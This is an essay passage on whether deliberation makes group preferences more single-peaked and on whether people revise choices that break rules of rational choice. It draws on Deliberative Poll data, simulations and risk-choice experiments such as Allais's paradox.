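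Single-peaked rankings prevent cycles because, when an odd number of residents are ordered along the line by their favourite option, the middle resident's favourite beats every other option by majority vote. Everyone whose favourite is at that point or further left prefers it to any option on its right, and they are a majority. The same argument works for options on its left.

The rankings in a large group almost never all fit one line, so researchers measure proximity to single-peakedness, S, which is the largest share of the group whose rankings are single-peaked on one common line. In the town, the line from patrols to the youth club fits six of the nine residents and no other line fits more, so S is 6/9.

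Suppose that after a discussion, two of the residents who ranked lighting last decide they prefer it to patrols. They now rank the youth club first, lighting second and patrols third. S rises to 8/9, and the cycle disappears because lighting now beats patrols by 5 to 4 and the youth club by 6 to 3. Nobody has changed their favourite, so each option is still the first choice of three residents.

If only one of them had switched, S would have risen to 7/9 but the cycle would have remained. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012) proves that a cycle can remain even when removing one voter would make the group perfectly single-peaked. For example, 50 people might rank patrols first, lighting second and the youth club third, while another 50 rank lighting, youth club, patrols, and one ranks youth club, patrols, lighting. S is then 100/101, yet patrols beat lighting by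 51 to 50, lighting beats the youth club by 100 to 1, and the youth club beats patrols by 51 to 50. Such cases are unusual. In simulations of a million randomly generated groups, those with a higher S were more likely to have a clear winner.

S also has a minimum, which is where the nine residents started. On a line of *k* options, a single-peaked ranking must put one of the two ends last, then one of the two ends of what remains second to last, and so on until only the favourite is left. That makes *k* − 1 choices between two ends, so 2ᵏ⁻¹ of the *k*! possible rankings fit any given line. If nobody ties any options, the share of a group that fits a line, averaged over all possible lines, is therefore 2ᵏ⁻¹/*k*!. S is the share that fits the best line, so it must be at least this average, which is 0.67 for three options, 0.33 for four and 0.13 for five.

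With three options, a ranking fits the line unless it puts the middle option last. S is therefore the share of people who do not rank the middle option last, using whichever line makes that share largest. The rise in S in the town meant only that fewer people ranked lighting last.

### Agreeing what the dispute is about

The political theorist Christian List has proposed that deliberation brings rankings closer to sharing a single dimension through meta-agreement, in which people agree on what dimension a dispute is about without agreeing on what to choose. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues explain the process with a choice between coal, gas and wind power.

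The argument has three steps. First, people discussing the choice come to see it as a trade-off between cost and the environment. They then learn enough to agree on the order of the options, from coal, the cheapest and dirtiest, through gas to wind, the cleanest and most expensive. Finally, each person decides how much to pay for a cleaner environment, picks a favourite and ranks the others by how far they are from it in that order. Someone who cares most about the environment ranks wind, gas, coal, and someone who cares most about cost ranks them in reverse, but both rankings fit the same order from coal to wind.

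Discussion might encourage people to rank options along a shared dimension because they have to defend their preferences with reasons that others can accept, which pushes them towards common terms. A person thinking alone could also work out the trade-off behind that dimension.

Sharing a single dimension requires more agreement than it seems to. Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, point out that people who agree on only one value, such as low cost, would all rank the options identically. To disagree along a line, they must agree on two values and agree that these are exact opposites, so that an option better on one is always worse on the other. Saving energy can be both cheap and clean, so it has no obvious place on a line from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean. People must also mean the same thing by both values and agree on the facts about every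 option.

Ottonelli and Porello conclude that meta-agreement can be harder to reach than agreement on a ranking. For example, feminists and liberals have both supported gender quotas despite having quite different ideas of equality. Ottonelli and Porello also think that demanding meta-agreement leaves too little room for different worldviews, because anyone who doesn't rank options along the accepted dimension can look irrational.

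They are right that a large group is unlikely to meet all these conditions. But List and colleagues need only some participants to move towards a common line, and S can rise well before everyone agrees on what the words mean. However, if S can rise without full meta-agreement, a rise in S is weak evidence that meta-agreement has occurred.

The economist Jonathan Aldred raised a related problem in 2004, using an example about hair length that Ottonelli and Porello recount. Someone may like very short and very long hair but dislike anything in between, so people can agree on the dimension and still have rankings that do not fit it. Ottonelli and Porello reply that this person must care about something other than length, such as looking cool. Even if so, a person with good reasons can still have a ranking that does not fit the group's dimension. A resident might reasonably think that a town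 should either run an airport with plenty of flights or close it, because a small one brings noise and subsidies for little benefit. Her ranking follows from her reasons, but it lowers S.

Rankings can also come to share a single dimension because people copy the rankings of politicians they identify with. If those politicians' rankings already fit one dimension, their followers' rankings will too, even if the followers have never thought about what the dimension represents. List and colleagues accept that this could happen, and Aldred suggests that deliberation might mostly work this way.

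*Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model* (2007) simulates copying without leaders, with people adopting the majority ranking among others whose views are close to their own. Cycles remain as common as before when people consider only those with very similar views. They become much rarer when people consider a wider range of views, but fewer different rankings survive. These simulated people give no reasons and learn nothing about the options, so conformity alone can make a group's preferences more orderly.

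### Thirteen issues in nine polls

List and colleagues ran the first empirical test of whether deliberation raises S. They used nine Deliberative Polls in which participants had ranked three to five options before and after the event. Texas electricity companies commissioned six of the polls, in which participants ranked ways of supplying power and, in three cases, also broader goals such as low cost and clean air. The others concerned Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, the future of the British monarchy, and two local issues in New Haven, Connecticut. This gave thirteen sets of rankings, each from 132 to 343 people.

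S rose by 0.101 on average. The researchers expected smaller gains on high-salience issues, those that had already received a lot of public attention, because people would have deliberated about them in everyday life. The results fit this expectation. The last two columns compare participants who scored above and below a cut-off on factual questions at the end of the event.

| Salience of the issue | Issues | Average S, before and after | Average change | Change among the better informed | Change among the less informed |
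|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (electricity supply, sharing tax revenue) | 7 | 0.486, 0.627 | 0.141 | 0.209 | 0.133 |
| Moderate (goals for electricity supply) | 3 | 0.308, 0.424 | 0.116 | 0.130 | 0.103 |
| High (monarchy, republic, airport) | 3 | 0.751, 0.745 | −0.006 | 0.081 | −0.106 |

The ten issues of low or moderate salience had an average gain of 0.134, and nine of the ten gains were statistically significant by the researchers' rough test. The test is rough because the line used to calculate S is chosen to fit the data, so nobody knows exactly how much S should vary by chance.

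The groups of issues differ in more than salience. All three high-salience questions offered three options, so S could not fall below 0.67 and had little room to rise, while the others offered four or five. List and colleagues therefore recalculated S as a share of the distance between its minimum and 1. The average gain was then 0.212 for low-salience issues and 0.149 for moderate ones, with a loss of 0.014 for high-salience ones. Less salient issues still gained more, but with only three high-salience issues, this pattern could depend on something else that those three share.

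Participants did not generally converge on the same first choice. List and colleagues measured agreement as the chance that two people drawn at random, with replacement, have the same first choice. Agreement rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell by 0.046 on average. Issues with larger gains in S tended to have larger falls in agreement (correlation −0.31).

However, this measure ignores everything below the first choice. If people choosing between four options come to agree only on which one is worst, that option can go at one end of the line. The other three then behave like a three-option choice, so S must be at least 0.67. A group that started at the floor of 0.33 would double its S without agreeing on a favourite or on any dimension that separates the remaining options. Something like this may have happened in Texas, where five of the polls offered conservation, fossil fuels,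 renewable energy and buying power from elsewhere. In all five, buying from elsewhere was at one end of the best-fitting line, and few people made it their first choice.

The order of the other three options also casts doubt on the idea that Texans had discovered a natural dimension, because it varied between polls. After deliberation, the line that best fit people's rankings ended with buying from elsewhere in all five polls, but the options before it were ordered fossil fuels, renewables, conservation in two polls; renewables, conservation, fossil fuels in two others; and fossil fuels, conservation, renewables in the fifth. People in different parts of the state may have formed different shared understandings of nearly the same choice. But nobody asked them what they thought the choice was about, so the lines are inferred only from their rankings.

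### People who had no first choice

The published figures suggest that the gains also came from more participants having a single first choice. In one Texas poll on electricity supply, S was calculated over all 232 participants both times, but the number with a single first choice rose from 149 in the first survey to 224 in the last. The number whose rankings fitted the best line rose from 94 to 129.

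That is an increase from 41 to 56 percent of all participants. But if everyone who fitted the line also had a first choice, the share who fitted it among people with a first choice fell from 63 to 58 percent. The rise in S would then come entirely from more people having a first choice. Two of the other Texas polls on electricity supply show the same reversal.

Repeating this calculation for all thirteen issues cuts the average gain from 0.101 to about 0.05. For the ten issues of low or moderate salience, the gain falls from 0.134 to about 0.06. These corrected figures are approximate, because some people with tied favourites may have counted as fitting the line. They still suggest that up to half of the average gain came from people who had no single favourite at first and gave a ranking by the end.

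If Converse was right that many people have no opinion on the issues that surveys ask about, giving them one may be a real benefit of deliberation. But it is a different benefit from getting people who already have opinions to see an issue in the same terms.

### What better-informed participants show about copying

To test whether people had merely copied politicians, List and colleagues compared better- and less-informed participants on the ten issues that had enough factual questions. If the gains came from learning and thinking, they should be larger among people who finished the event knowing more. They were larger on all ten issues, averaging 0.147 among the better informed and 0.052 among the rest.

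The comparison is useful but does not rule out copying. The researchers did not assign anyone to be well informed, and people who score well at the end may differ from others in education or interest in politics. Those who learn most about an issue are also likely to learn where politicians stand on it, so they may be the best at copying. Freeder and colleagues' finding about knowledge of party positions makes this a real possibility. People can copy leaders only if those leaders have taken a clear position, so copying is more plausible for the monarchy than for an obscure question about local taxes.

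S fell among less-informed participants on all three high-salience issues. In Australia, the clearest example, participants' rankings before deliberation best fitted a line with a directly elected president in the middle, between the Queen and a president appointed by parliament. Afterwards, the best line had the appointed president in the middle, and that option beat both of its rivals. S rose from 0.79 to 0.88 among better-informed participants but fell from 0.86 to 0.68 among the less informed, apparently because many of them still had rankings that fitted the old line. Their own preferences need not have become more confused, because S can fall when a group is halfway between two ways of seeing an issue.

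Australia also offers some evidence that deliberation caused the change. Researchers later reinterviewed 227 people from the first survey who had not attended, and their best line and winning option had not changed. Both were also the same in a separate sample of more than 3,000 voters after the referendum. But neither group was randomly assigned, and the people who chose to attend may have been more open to changing their minds.

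### The New Haven experiment

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues used the March 2002 New Haven Deliberative Poll to separate the effects of formal discussion from those of the rest of the poll (*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, 2010).

The 132 participants discussed whether the local airport should maintain, expand or end its passenger flights, and how towns should share the tax revenue from new businesses. Towns could keep all the revenue, share it by voluntary agreement, share it with state incentives, or be required by the state to share it. These four options have an obvious order, from no sharing to compulsory sharing.

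The researchers randomly assigned half of the sixteen small groups to discuss revenue-sharing on Saturday morning and the airport in the afternoon, and the other half to do the reverse. On Sunday everyone returned to both subjects. Participants answered the same questions in a telephone interview before the event, then on paper after the first session and again at the end. By the end of the first session, both halves had received the same booklet and had the same weeks to prepare, but only one half had formally discussed revenue-sharing.

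| S for revenue-sharing | First interview | After the first session | End of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed revenue-sharing first | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Discussed the airport first | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| All participants | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

In each half, most or all of the increase came in the period when its members discussed revenue-sharing. Among those who had discussed only the airport, the figure rose slightly, from 0.56 to 0.63, which gives an idea of how much came from preparation, answering on paper and the event's general atmosphere.

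The fairest single comparison is between the two halves after the first session, when S was 0.78 in one and 0.63 in the other. The gap of 0.15 has a standard error of about 0.08, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because people in the same small group influence one another. The gap alone is suggestive but not conclusive. The half with the lower score caught up as soon as it discussed the same subject, which makes the evidence much stronger.

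The gain also remains after excluding people without a first choice. Among the rest, the share whose rankings fitted the line rose from about 57 to 82 percent over the whole event.

People's favourites also moved towards the middle of the line, which can raise S even if they rank the other options no better than before. Of those with a first choice, 52 percent favoured voluntary or state-encouraged sharing before the event and 73 percent did at the end. Someone who favours one of these middle options can rank the other three in three of the six possible orders and still fit the line, while someone who favours an extreme can do so in only one. If people ranked the remaining options at random, the movement towards the middle would have raised S by about 0.07. This is a quarter of the gain, so most of the gain needs another explanation.

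Less guessing is a plausible explanation for the rise in S, the share of people whose rankings fit a single line. Someone who ranks four options at random has a one in three chance of fitting any given line. If everyone else fitted it perfectly, S would rise from 0.52 to 0.80 as the share of guessers fell from 72 to 30 percent. Real participants were not so neatly divided, but they knew little at the start. They answered only 25 percent of the questions about revenue-sharing correctly in the first interview, compared with 60 percent at the end. Among those who discussed revenue-sharing first, the figure rose from 24 to 64 percent after one session, compared with a rise from 27 to 34 percent among the others.

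This is compatible with meta-agreement, since people who do not understand the options cannot put them in order. It also means that S could have risen mainly because people now understood the four options. Participants are less likely to have copied an ordering from politicians here, because politicians had barely discussed revenue-sharing and the local newspaper had mentioned it only seven times in the previous year. Participants could instead have taken an ordering from the booklet or the expert panels.

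On the airport, S rose only from 0.77 to 0.81 over the event. In the first session it rose by 0.01 among the people discussing the airport and by 0.06 among those discussing revenue-sharing, so there is no sign that formal discussion helped. The newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the previous year. Farrar and colleagues think participants had already formed firmer views, which is consistent with the pattern across the nine polls. But the airport question also had three options instead of four, which left less room for S to rise, and one poll can't separate that effect from the effect of salience.

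### When people hold on to their own opinions

All thirteen issues had an option that beat every other in pairwise votes, both before and after deliberation. Higher S makes cycles less likely, but these polls had no cycles to remove, so they can't show whether deliberation would remove them elsewhere. That remains a question for theory and simulation.

Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) simulated deliberation in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*. Deliberation usually helped, but when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, it tended to create cycles instead of eliminating them. This happened whether or not the participants reached meta-agreement.

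Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, explains the model and repeats part of the work with 51 simulated voters and three options. The voters take turns to announce their rankings. After each announcement, every other voter considers the rankings that lie between their own and the announced one, and adopts the one that minimises

√(*b* × (distance from own ranking)² + (1 − *b*) × (distance from announced ranking)²)

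where *b* is the voter's bias. At 0.5, voters give both rankings equal weight, and close to 1 they hardly move. Sahrani tried three ways of measuring the distance between rankings. When bias was below 0.73, no group ended in a cycle under any of them. Between about 0.73 and 0.85, one measure turned even groups that had started without a cycle into groups with one.

At those levels of bias, the voters ended up with only three rankings. Three rankings are enough to make a cycle if they are the ones the nine residents began with. S still stayed fairly high, because removing the least common of three rankings never removes more than a third of the group. In this part of the simulation, S would misleadingly suggest success.

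The result is a useful warning, but it may have little relevance to real discussions. It appeared under only one of the three measures of distance, and there is no obvious reason to think people compare rankings that way. Sahrani also notes that the simulated voters exchange only rankings. They never explain why they prefer an option or learn anything about it, so the model leaves out the process that List and colleagues consider most important. In a different model of Sahrani's, where voters also discuss candidates' policy positions, deliberation reduced cycles and raised S.

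Rafiee Rad and Roy raise another difficulty, which arises when people like two or more options equally. The condition that prevents cycles is then looser and allows preferences to have a flat top instead of a single peak. Their simulations suggest that deliberation tends to bring groups closer to this condition, but they argue that the usual reasoning from meta-agreement to single-peakedness does not explain why. Ties are common in practice. In the poll on the British monarchy, S was 0.65 both before and after deliberation. The minimum without ties is 0.67, so some respondents must have ranked options equally.

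Researchers have done little since 2013 to test List and colleagues' results on new groups of citizens. Cozic and Roy (2024), in their *Introduction* to a special issue on deliberation and voting, describe nine papers, most of them theoretical. The one field study of citizens' preferences examined the value of ecosystems and compared how deliberation affected two voting methods. None of the nine, as Cozic and Roy describe them, measures whether S rises. America in One Room was a large study, and Sahrani could use its data to check how well a model predicted changes of opinion. The data could not be used to measure S, because participants rated proposals separately and did not give full rankings.

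### Why S says little about any one person

Any one person's ranking without ties is single-peaked on some line, because the options can be placed in her order of preference. Single-peakedness therefore constrains an individual's ranking only when someone else has chosen the line. S measures how well a person's ranking fits with other people's. Someone who would rather see the airport expanded or closed than left as it is has a coherent ranking, whether or not her neighbours share it.

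An individual can therefore become less coherent while S rises. Suppose one of the residents ranks lighting last because the streets in her neighbourhood are already bright. In the discussion she hears that lighting is the sensible compromise and moves it to second place, without changing her mind about the streets. S rises, but her ranking no longer follows from what she believes.

The New Haven poll provides some more direct evidence about individuals, because participants both rated and ranked the options. Someone who rates expanding the airport above closing it should also rank it higher. Farrar and colleagues measured how well ratings predicted rankings, on a scale where 0 means no help. The figure rose from 0.48 to 0.68 for expanding the airport against closing it, and from 0.10 to 0.37 for voluntary or encouraged sharing against compulsory sharing. It fell slightly, from 0.38 to 0.35,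 for both kinds of sharing against local control.

These results suggest that some people's answers came to fit together better. But at the end of the event, participants were answering the questions for the third time, and on paper instead of by telephone, which makes it easier to check one answer against another. No group answered all three times without deliberating.

The rankings could not have revealed the contradiction Ruth started with. The researchers asked people for their first choice, then their second, and so on, and counted whatever was left as their last. If Ruth named patrols first and lighting second, they would record the youth club as third and treat her preferences as consistent. To find out that she also prefers the youth club to patrols, they would have to ask her to compare the options two at a time.

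## Whether people correct choices that break the rules of rational choice

If an interviewer shows Ruth that her three budget choices go in a circle, she could change one or say that she meant all three. Economists and psychologists have run tests like this since the 1960s, mostly with gambles for money. In one of the most careful, people who saw that they had broken a rule they wanted to follow changed their choices about half the time and gave up the rule much less often. They usually fixed circular preferences but were less willing to fix violations of independence, a more disputed rule. In another experiment, arguments against independence persuaded as many people as arguments for it. Group discussion helps when someone can show that one option is better, but otherwise it has done little to make choices more consistent.

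### Three rules and a famous pair of choices

Transitivity rules out circular preferences like Ruth's.

Under the dominance rule, people should choose one gamble over another if it gives them at least as good a chance of winning more than any given amount, and a better chance for some amounts. For example, they should prefer a six-in-nine chance of winning $2 to a five-in-nine chance.

Under the independence rule, a person who prefers one option to another should still prefer it when both have the same chance of being replaced by the same third outcome. If Ruth prefers a train ticket to a concert ticket, she should also prefer a 50% chance of the train ticket to a 50% chance of the concert ticket, if she gets nothing otherwise.

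The French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in the early 1950s that leads many people to break this last rule. *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* gives the usual payoffs, which are easiest to compare as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
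| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

People first choose between gambles A and B, then between C and D. They generally choose A, because it pays $1 million for certain, and then D, because a 10 percent chance of $5 million looks better than an 11 percent chance of $1 million. But if each gamble is a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

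Expected utility theory, which includes all three rules, gives each prize a value *u* and weights it by its probability. If $0 has a value of zero, choosing A means that *u*($1m) is greater than 0.10*u*($5m) + 0.89*u*($1m), which simplifies to

0.11*u*($1m) > 0.10*u*($5m)

Choosing D means exactly the reverse, so no set of values fits both choices.

Allais thought the pattern was reasonable. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose own theory ruled it out, made the same choices when Allais presented them to him in 1952. After thinking it over, Savage reversed one of his preferences and wrote that he had "corrected an error". *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) analyses this change as a piece of reasoning.

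Some violations may come from random error. In a related test, the common ratio test, researchers offer a safer and a riskier gamble, then divide the chance of winning each by four. Independence requires the same choice both times. But the gambles differ less in value when the chances are smaller, so people may pick the wrong one more often. Suppose that people who really prefer the safer gamble choose it 95 percent of the time at first and 68 percent of the time after the cut. Then 30 percent of them will switch from safe to risky and only 3 percent from risky to safe. This would look like a systematic rejection of independence even though everyone's preferences satisfy it. Economists are still studying what the common ratio effect means when choices are partly random (Echenique and Tserenjigmid 2026).

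### Arguments for and against the rule

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether others would follow Savage after hearing the case for doing so. They gave 29 people a choice like Allais's. Those who broke the rule then read an argument for keeping it, and those who kept it read Allais's argument for breaking it. When everyone chose again, breaking the rule was still the most common pattern. Nielsen and Rehbeck note in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) that few people revised their choices. However, the study was very small and used hypothetical payoffs.

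Researchers have since repeated the experiment with 147 students who could win real money. At first, 60 of them broke the rule and 87 kept it. After reading the arguments, 32 of the 60 (53 percent) switched to keeping it and 33 of the 87 (38 percent) switched to breaking it, so the number of violators went from 60 to 61. The argument for the rule was more persuasive, but more students had kept the rule at first, so the switches nearly cancelled out. In politics, Jackman and Sniderman also found that counter-arguments moved people off consistent positions as well as onto them.

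The arguments did change which violations people committed. At first, students broke the rule about equally often in the direction Allais defended and in the opposite direction, roughly as random error would predict. Afterwards, 50 of them broke it Allais's way and only 11 the other way. They had been given no argument for the opposite pattern, and it is hard to think of one. The exercise seems to have removed some mistakes and left a real disagreement about the rule, so the students' choices became easier to defend but no more consistent by Savage's standard.

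### Asking people which rules they want to follow

Slovic and Tversky's participants had never said that they accepted the rule, so Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked theirs which rules they accepted. They recruited 110 people, mainly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and showed them rules as diagrams with coloured circles standing for unknown gambles. Participants decided whether to let each rule choose for them or to make the choice themselves. For example, if someone accepted transitivity and picked gamble A over B and B over C, they would automatically receive A rather than C if the choice between those two came up for payment.

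The participants then made 33 choices between gambles, which the researchers had picked because earlier studies had found many violations. Afterwards, each participant saw every case in which their choices broke a rule they had accepted. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing. The screen showed no recommendation, and the revised answers could also count for payment.

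About 85 percent of participants accepted each rule, but accepting a rule didn't help them follow it. People who had accepted a rule broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table shows how participants resolved the 468 conflicts.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other changes |
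|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 8% |
| Keep the favourite when another option disappears | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 2% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Keep a preference when a shared part of both gambles changes | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 5% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 1% |
| All rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |

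The overall figure of 47 percent depends heavily on which questions the researchers asked, since two fifths of the conflicts concerned dominance. The separate rows are more informative. For transitivity, participants changed their choices thirteen times as often as they dropped the rule. They also nearly always wanted to give the same answer when a question was repeated, which suggests that people regard at least some of their test-retest inconsistency as a mistake.

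The low figure for dominance is strange, because dominance was the most popular of the six rules and is the hardest to argue against. Dominance, independence and the rule about shared parts all involve mixing probabilities, and Nielsen and Rehbeck can't tell whether people stood by the choices that broke these rules or didn't see the conflict. For dominance, it's much more likely that people didn't see it, since nobody has an obvious reason to want a worse chance of the same money. If so, many of the people who left independence conflicts alone may not have been rejecting that rule either.

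Tiredness probably also led participants to leave some conflicts unresolved. In a version where participants paid $1 to choose for themselves, they accepted more rules and so faced more conflicts. They left 33 percent of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to address a given rule and 65 percent at their last.

### Correcting a mistake or pleasing the experimenter

Participants who see a rule and a choice that breaks it may guess what the experimenter wants them to do. To measure this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity, for example, was that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. Only 11 percent of participants accepted these opposite rules. When their choices conflicted with one, they changed the choices to fit it 20 percent of the time and dropped the rule 35 percent of the time.

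If that 20 percent roughly measures confusion and obedience, they account for less than half of the 47 percent who changed their choices to fit the sensible rules. The gap is similar among participants who had accepted both a rule and its opposite, so it probably doesn't arise only because people who accept the opposite rules are unusual. These participants changed their choices to fit the sensible rule 40 percent of the time and to fit its opposite 19 percent of the time.

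The evidence is much weaker for independence on its own. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated that part of the experiment online with 500 people. Three quarters accepted independence and a quarter accepted its opposite, so most could tell the two apart in the abstract. But when people's choices broke the rule they had accepted, 31 percent changed the choices to fit it, whether the rule was independence or its opposite. Similar shares dropped the rule instead, 24 percent for independence and 22 percent for its opposite. Online participants tend to pay less attention, which would blur any difference. Still, this result does not support the idea that people who revise towards independence are recognising a mistake.

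The more reflective participants also didn't favor independence more than the others did. Those who scored below average on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the rule (36 percent versus 17 percent). Those who scored above average did each about equally often (27 percent versus 30 percent).

One participant said the choices that broke the rule had been the most troubling to make, and switched them all to what the rule would pick. Someone who can hardly choose between two gambles may welcome a rule that settles the matter, which is different from correcting a clear mistake or simply obeying. If the same is true of Ruth, her circular preference comes from three nearly equal options, and fixing it tells us little about what she wants.

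Organisers can also push people towards an unsound rule. In exercises to value states of health for the Global Burden of Disease project, participants had to revise pairs of answers that the organisers considered logically inconsistent. Critics have since argued that a perfectly consistent person could have given such answers.

### Whether groups choose more consistently

None of these participants talked to one another. Bone, Hey and Suckling (1999), in *Are Groups More (or Less) Consistent Than Individuals?*, gave the common ratio test to pairs of people who had to agree on their choices. The pairs were inconsistent in almost the same way as individuals. With one exception, the researchers also found no sign that taking part in a pair had made the members themselves more consistent.

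Groups do better when one option is provably best. In *Individual and Group Decision Making Under Risk* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2007), students drew cards from the left or right side of a screen. The cards were arranged in one of two equally likely ways. In the first, the left side had four black cards and two white ones, and the right side had six black ones. In the second, the left had two black and four white, and the right had six white. Students drew a card from the left, put it back, learned which colour would win and drew again from either side.

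If black wins and the first card was black, the first arrangement is twice as likely as the second. The right side then has a 2/3, or 6/9, chance of winning, and the left has a (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3), or 5/9, chance, so students should switch. After a losing card they should stay on the left, where the chance is 4/9, compared with 3/9 on the right. At the end of the session, the researchers offered these students, and others who had done a similar card task, a direct choice between a 5/9 and a 6/9 chance of winning on the roll of a die. The table shows how often people made the worse choice in each case.

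| Who chose | Worse choice, card task | Worse choice, plain odds |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 29.4% | 8.7% |
| Two people | 24.3% | 3.0% |
| Three people | 9.2% | 0% |

In the card task, the difference between one person and two could be due to chance, but the improvement with three could not. Voting alone can't explain that improvement. If each person is wrong 29.4 percent of the time, a majority of three will be wrong about 21 percent of the time, but the groups of three were wrong only 9.2 percent of the time. So talking helped, but people who saw the answer didn't always convince the others. If they had, a group would have failed only when all three members would have failed alone, which is 2.5 percent of the time.

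Charness and colleagues conclude that these violations are errors, because they become rarer when the problem is clearer and when people can consult one another. This argument is persuasive for violations of dominance, but it doesn't apply to the common ratio test, where Bone and colleagues' pairs were as inconsistent after consulting each other as before.

### What people take away from the group

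To find out whether any gain lasts, researchers have to test people alone again afterwards. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016) did this in *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*, with 156 students in 52 sets of three. Everyone first chose alone. Then some sets chose as groups, either by majority or unanimously, while the others kept choosing alone. Finally, everyone chose alone again.

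One kind of question hid a dominated gamble:

| Gamble | Chances of each prize |
|---|---|
| First | 20% for €35, 5% for €30, 15% for €5, 60% for nothing |
| Second | 25% for €35, 10% for €10, 5% for €5, 60% for nothing |

The second option is better because it raises the €30 prize to €35 and two thirds of the €5 prizes to €10. But people who compare the prizes and ignore the chances choose the first, because its prizes are €35, €30 and €5, while the second option's are €35, €10 and €5.

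| Share choosing the better gamble | Alone, before | Middle stage | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group stage | 43% | 49% | 56% |
| Majority groups | 43% | 64% | 62% |
| Unanimous groups | 32% | 49% | 50% |

Students who never joined a group improved by 13 percentage points through practice, so being in a group added only about 6 points to the lasting gain. This effect varied widely between groups. In nearly 40 percent of them, someone pointed out that one gamble was better whatever happened, and members of those groups chose much better afterwards, even alone. Members of the other groups did no better than the students without a group. The researchers didn't decide which groups would hear the argument, and in the majority condition, the groups that heard it had already been choosing better. Still, the results suggest that people kept using the argument after they left the group,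 and that discussion without it didn't improve their choices.

On Allais-type questions, group discussion produced no lasting gain in consistency. In the common ratio test, groups were less consistent than individuals, and voting explains why. Suppose one member prefers the safe gamble both times, another prefers the risky one both times, and the third prefers the safe one first and the risky one second. The safe gamble wins the first vote two to one, and the risky gamble wins the second by the same margin. The group breaks the rule even though two of its three members follow it, much as consistent voters can produce a majority cycle. When the students chose alone again, the effect had largely disappeared.

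### From gambles to budgets and principles

Most political questions are more like the Allais choices than like the hidden dominated gamble, because nobody can prove which answer is right. Without such proof, discussion can do harm, even on a question of fact. In *Does consultation improve decision-making?*, Isopi, Nosenzo and Starmer (2014) asked 342 students whether Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky had painted each of two pictures. Of those who first chatted online for five minutes in groups of six, 51 percent got both pictures wrong, compared with 29 percent of those who had not chatted. Members of unanimous groups rated the discussion most helpful, at 6.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.4 in groups where no majority agreed. With only two pictures, the experiment can't show how often discussion misleads people, but it does show that people can find a discussion helpful when it has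 produced agreement without better answers.

Of the three rules, transitivity is the easiest to apply to politics, because Ruth can follow it without knowing any probabilities. A Deliberative Poll could ask participants to compare policies two at a time, show them any circles in their choices and let them revise. Nielsen and Rehbeck's results suggest that most people would revise. But Ruth can break her circle by reversing any one of her three choices, and each reversal puts a different option on top, so the rule doesn't determine whether the town should pay for patrols, lighting or the youth club.

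Independence is less suited to moral questions. Suppose a rehabilitation scheme has one place left and two prisoners need it about equally. An official slightly prefers to give it to the first, but would rather toss a coin than choose either, because a coin gives both a fair chance. Independence forbids this. If giving the place to the first prisoner is better than giving it to the second, it must also be better than a coin toss between them. Many people would reject the rule rather than the coin toss, and it would be odd to call that a mistake. One could reply that "winning a fair toss" and "being picked by an official" are different outcomes, which makes the official's preferences consistent. But if people may describe outcomes as finely as they like, they can make almost any violation look consistent.

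In *On choice inconsistency*, Oliver argues that it is a mistake to treat inconsistent choices as errors, because no planner can know all the desires behind them. This is a good reason not to correct people's choices for them, but a weaker objection to Nielsen and Rehbeck's method, in which people decide for themselves whether they have made a mistake.

The low stakes also limit what these experiments can show about politics. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants earned an average of about $14, and none of them had a party, a reputation or a principle at stake. It is easy to admit a mistake about a 20 percent chance of $10. Someone who has spent twenty years arguing for longer prison sentences may find it easier to drop a rule about consistency, or find a new reason for the sentences, than to change their position. The nearest political evidence is Coppock and Green's experiment on contradictory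 views about public spending, but they didn't first ask whether people wanted those views to fit together.

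## Whether participants adopt the framing they are given

Ruth could make all her choices consistent by sticking to whatever she said first, even if she had no good reason for it. People did something similar in pricing experiments, where they anchored on an irrelevant number and gave later answers that were orderly relative to it. Consistent answers at the end of a Deliberative Poll therefore don't show that participants arrived with a preference or worked one out. Discussion can counter a frame's influence when group members have seen different frames, but it does less when they have all seen the same one. Participants in a Deliberative Poll all read the same booklet. The polls don't seem to lean left or right overall, but that doesn't show how much the framing shaped any one result. To find out, researchers would have to give separate groups different but fair framings of the same issue.

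### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, two wines and a box of chocolates. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay for it. Any student might have to buy a product on the terms they had given, so careless answers could cost them money.

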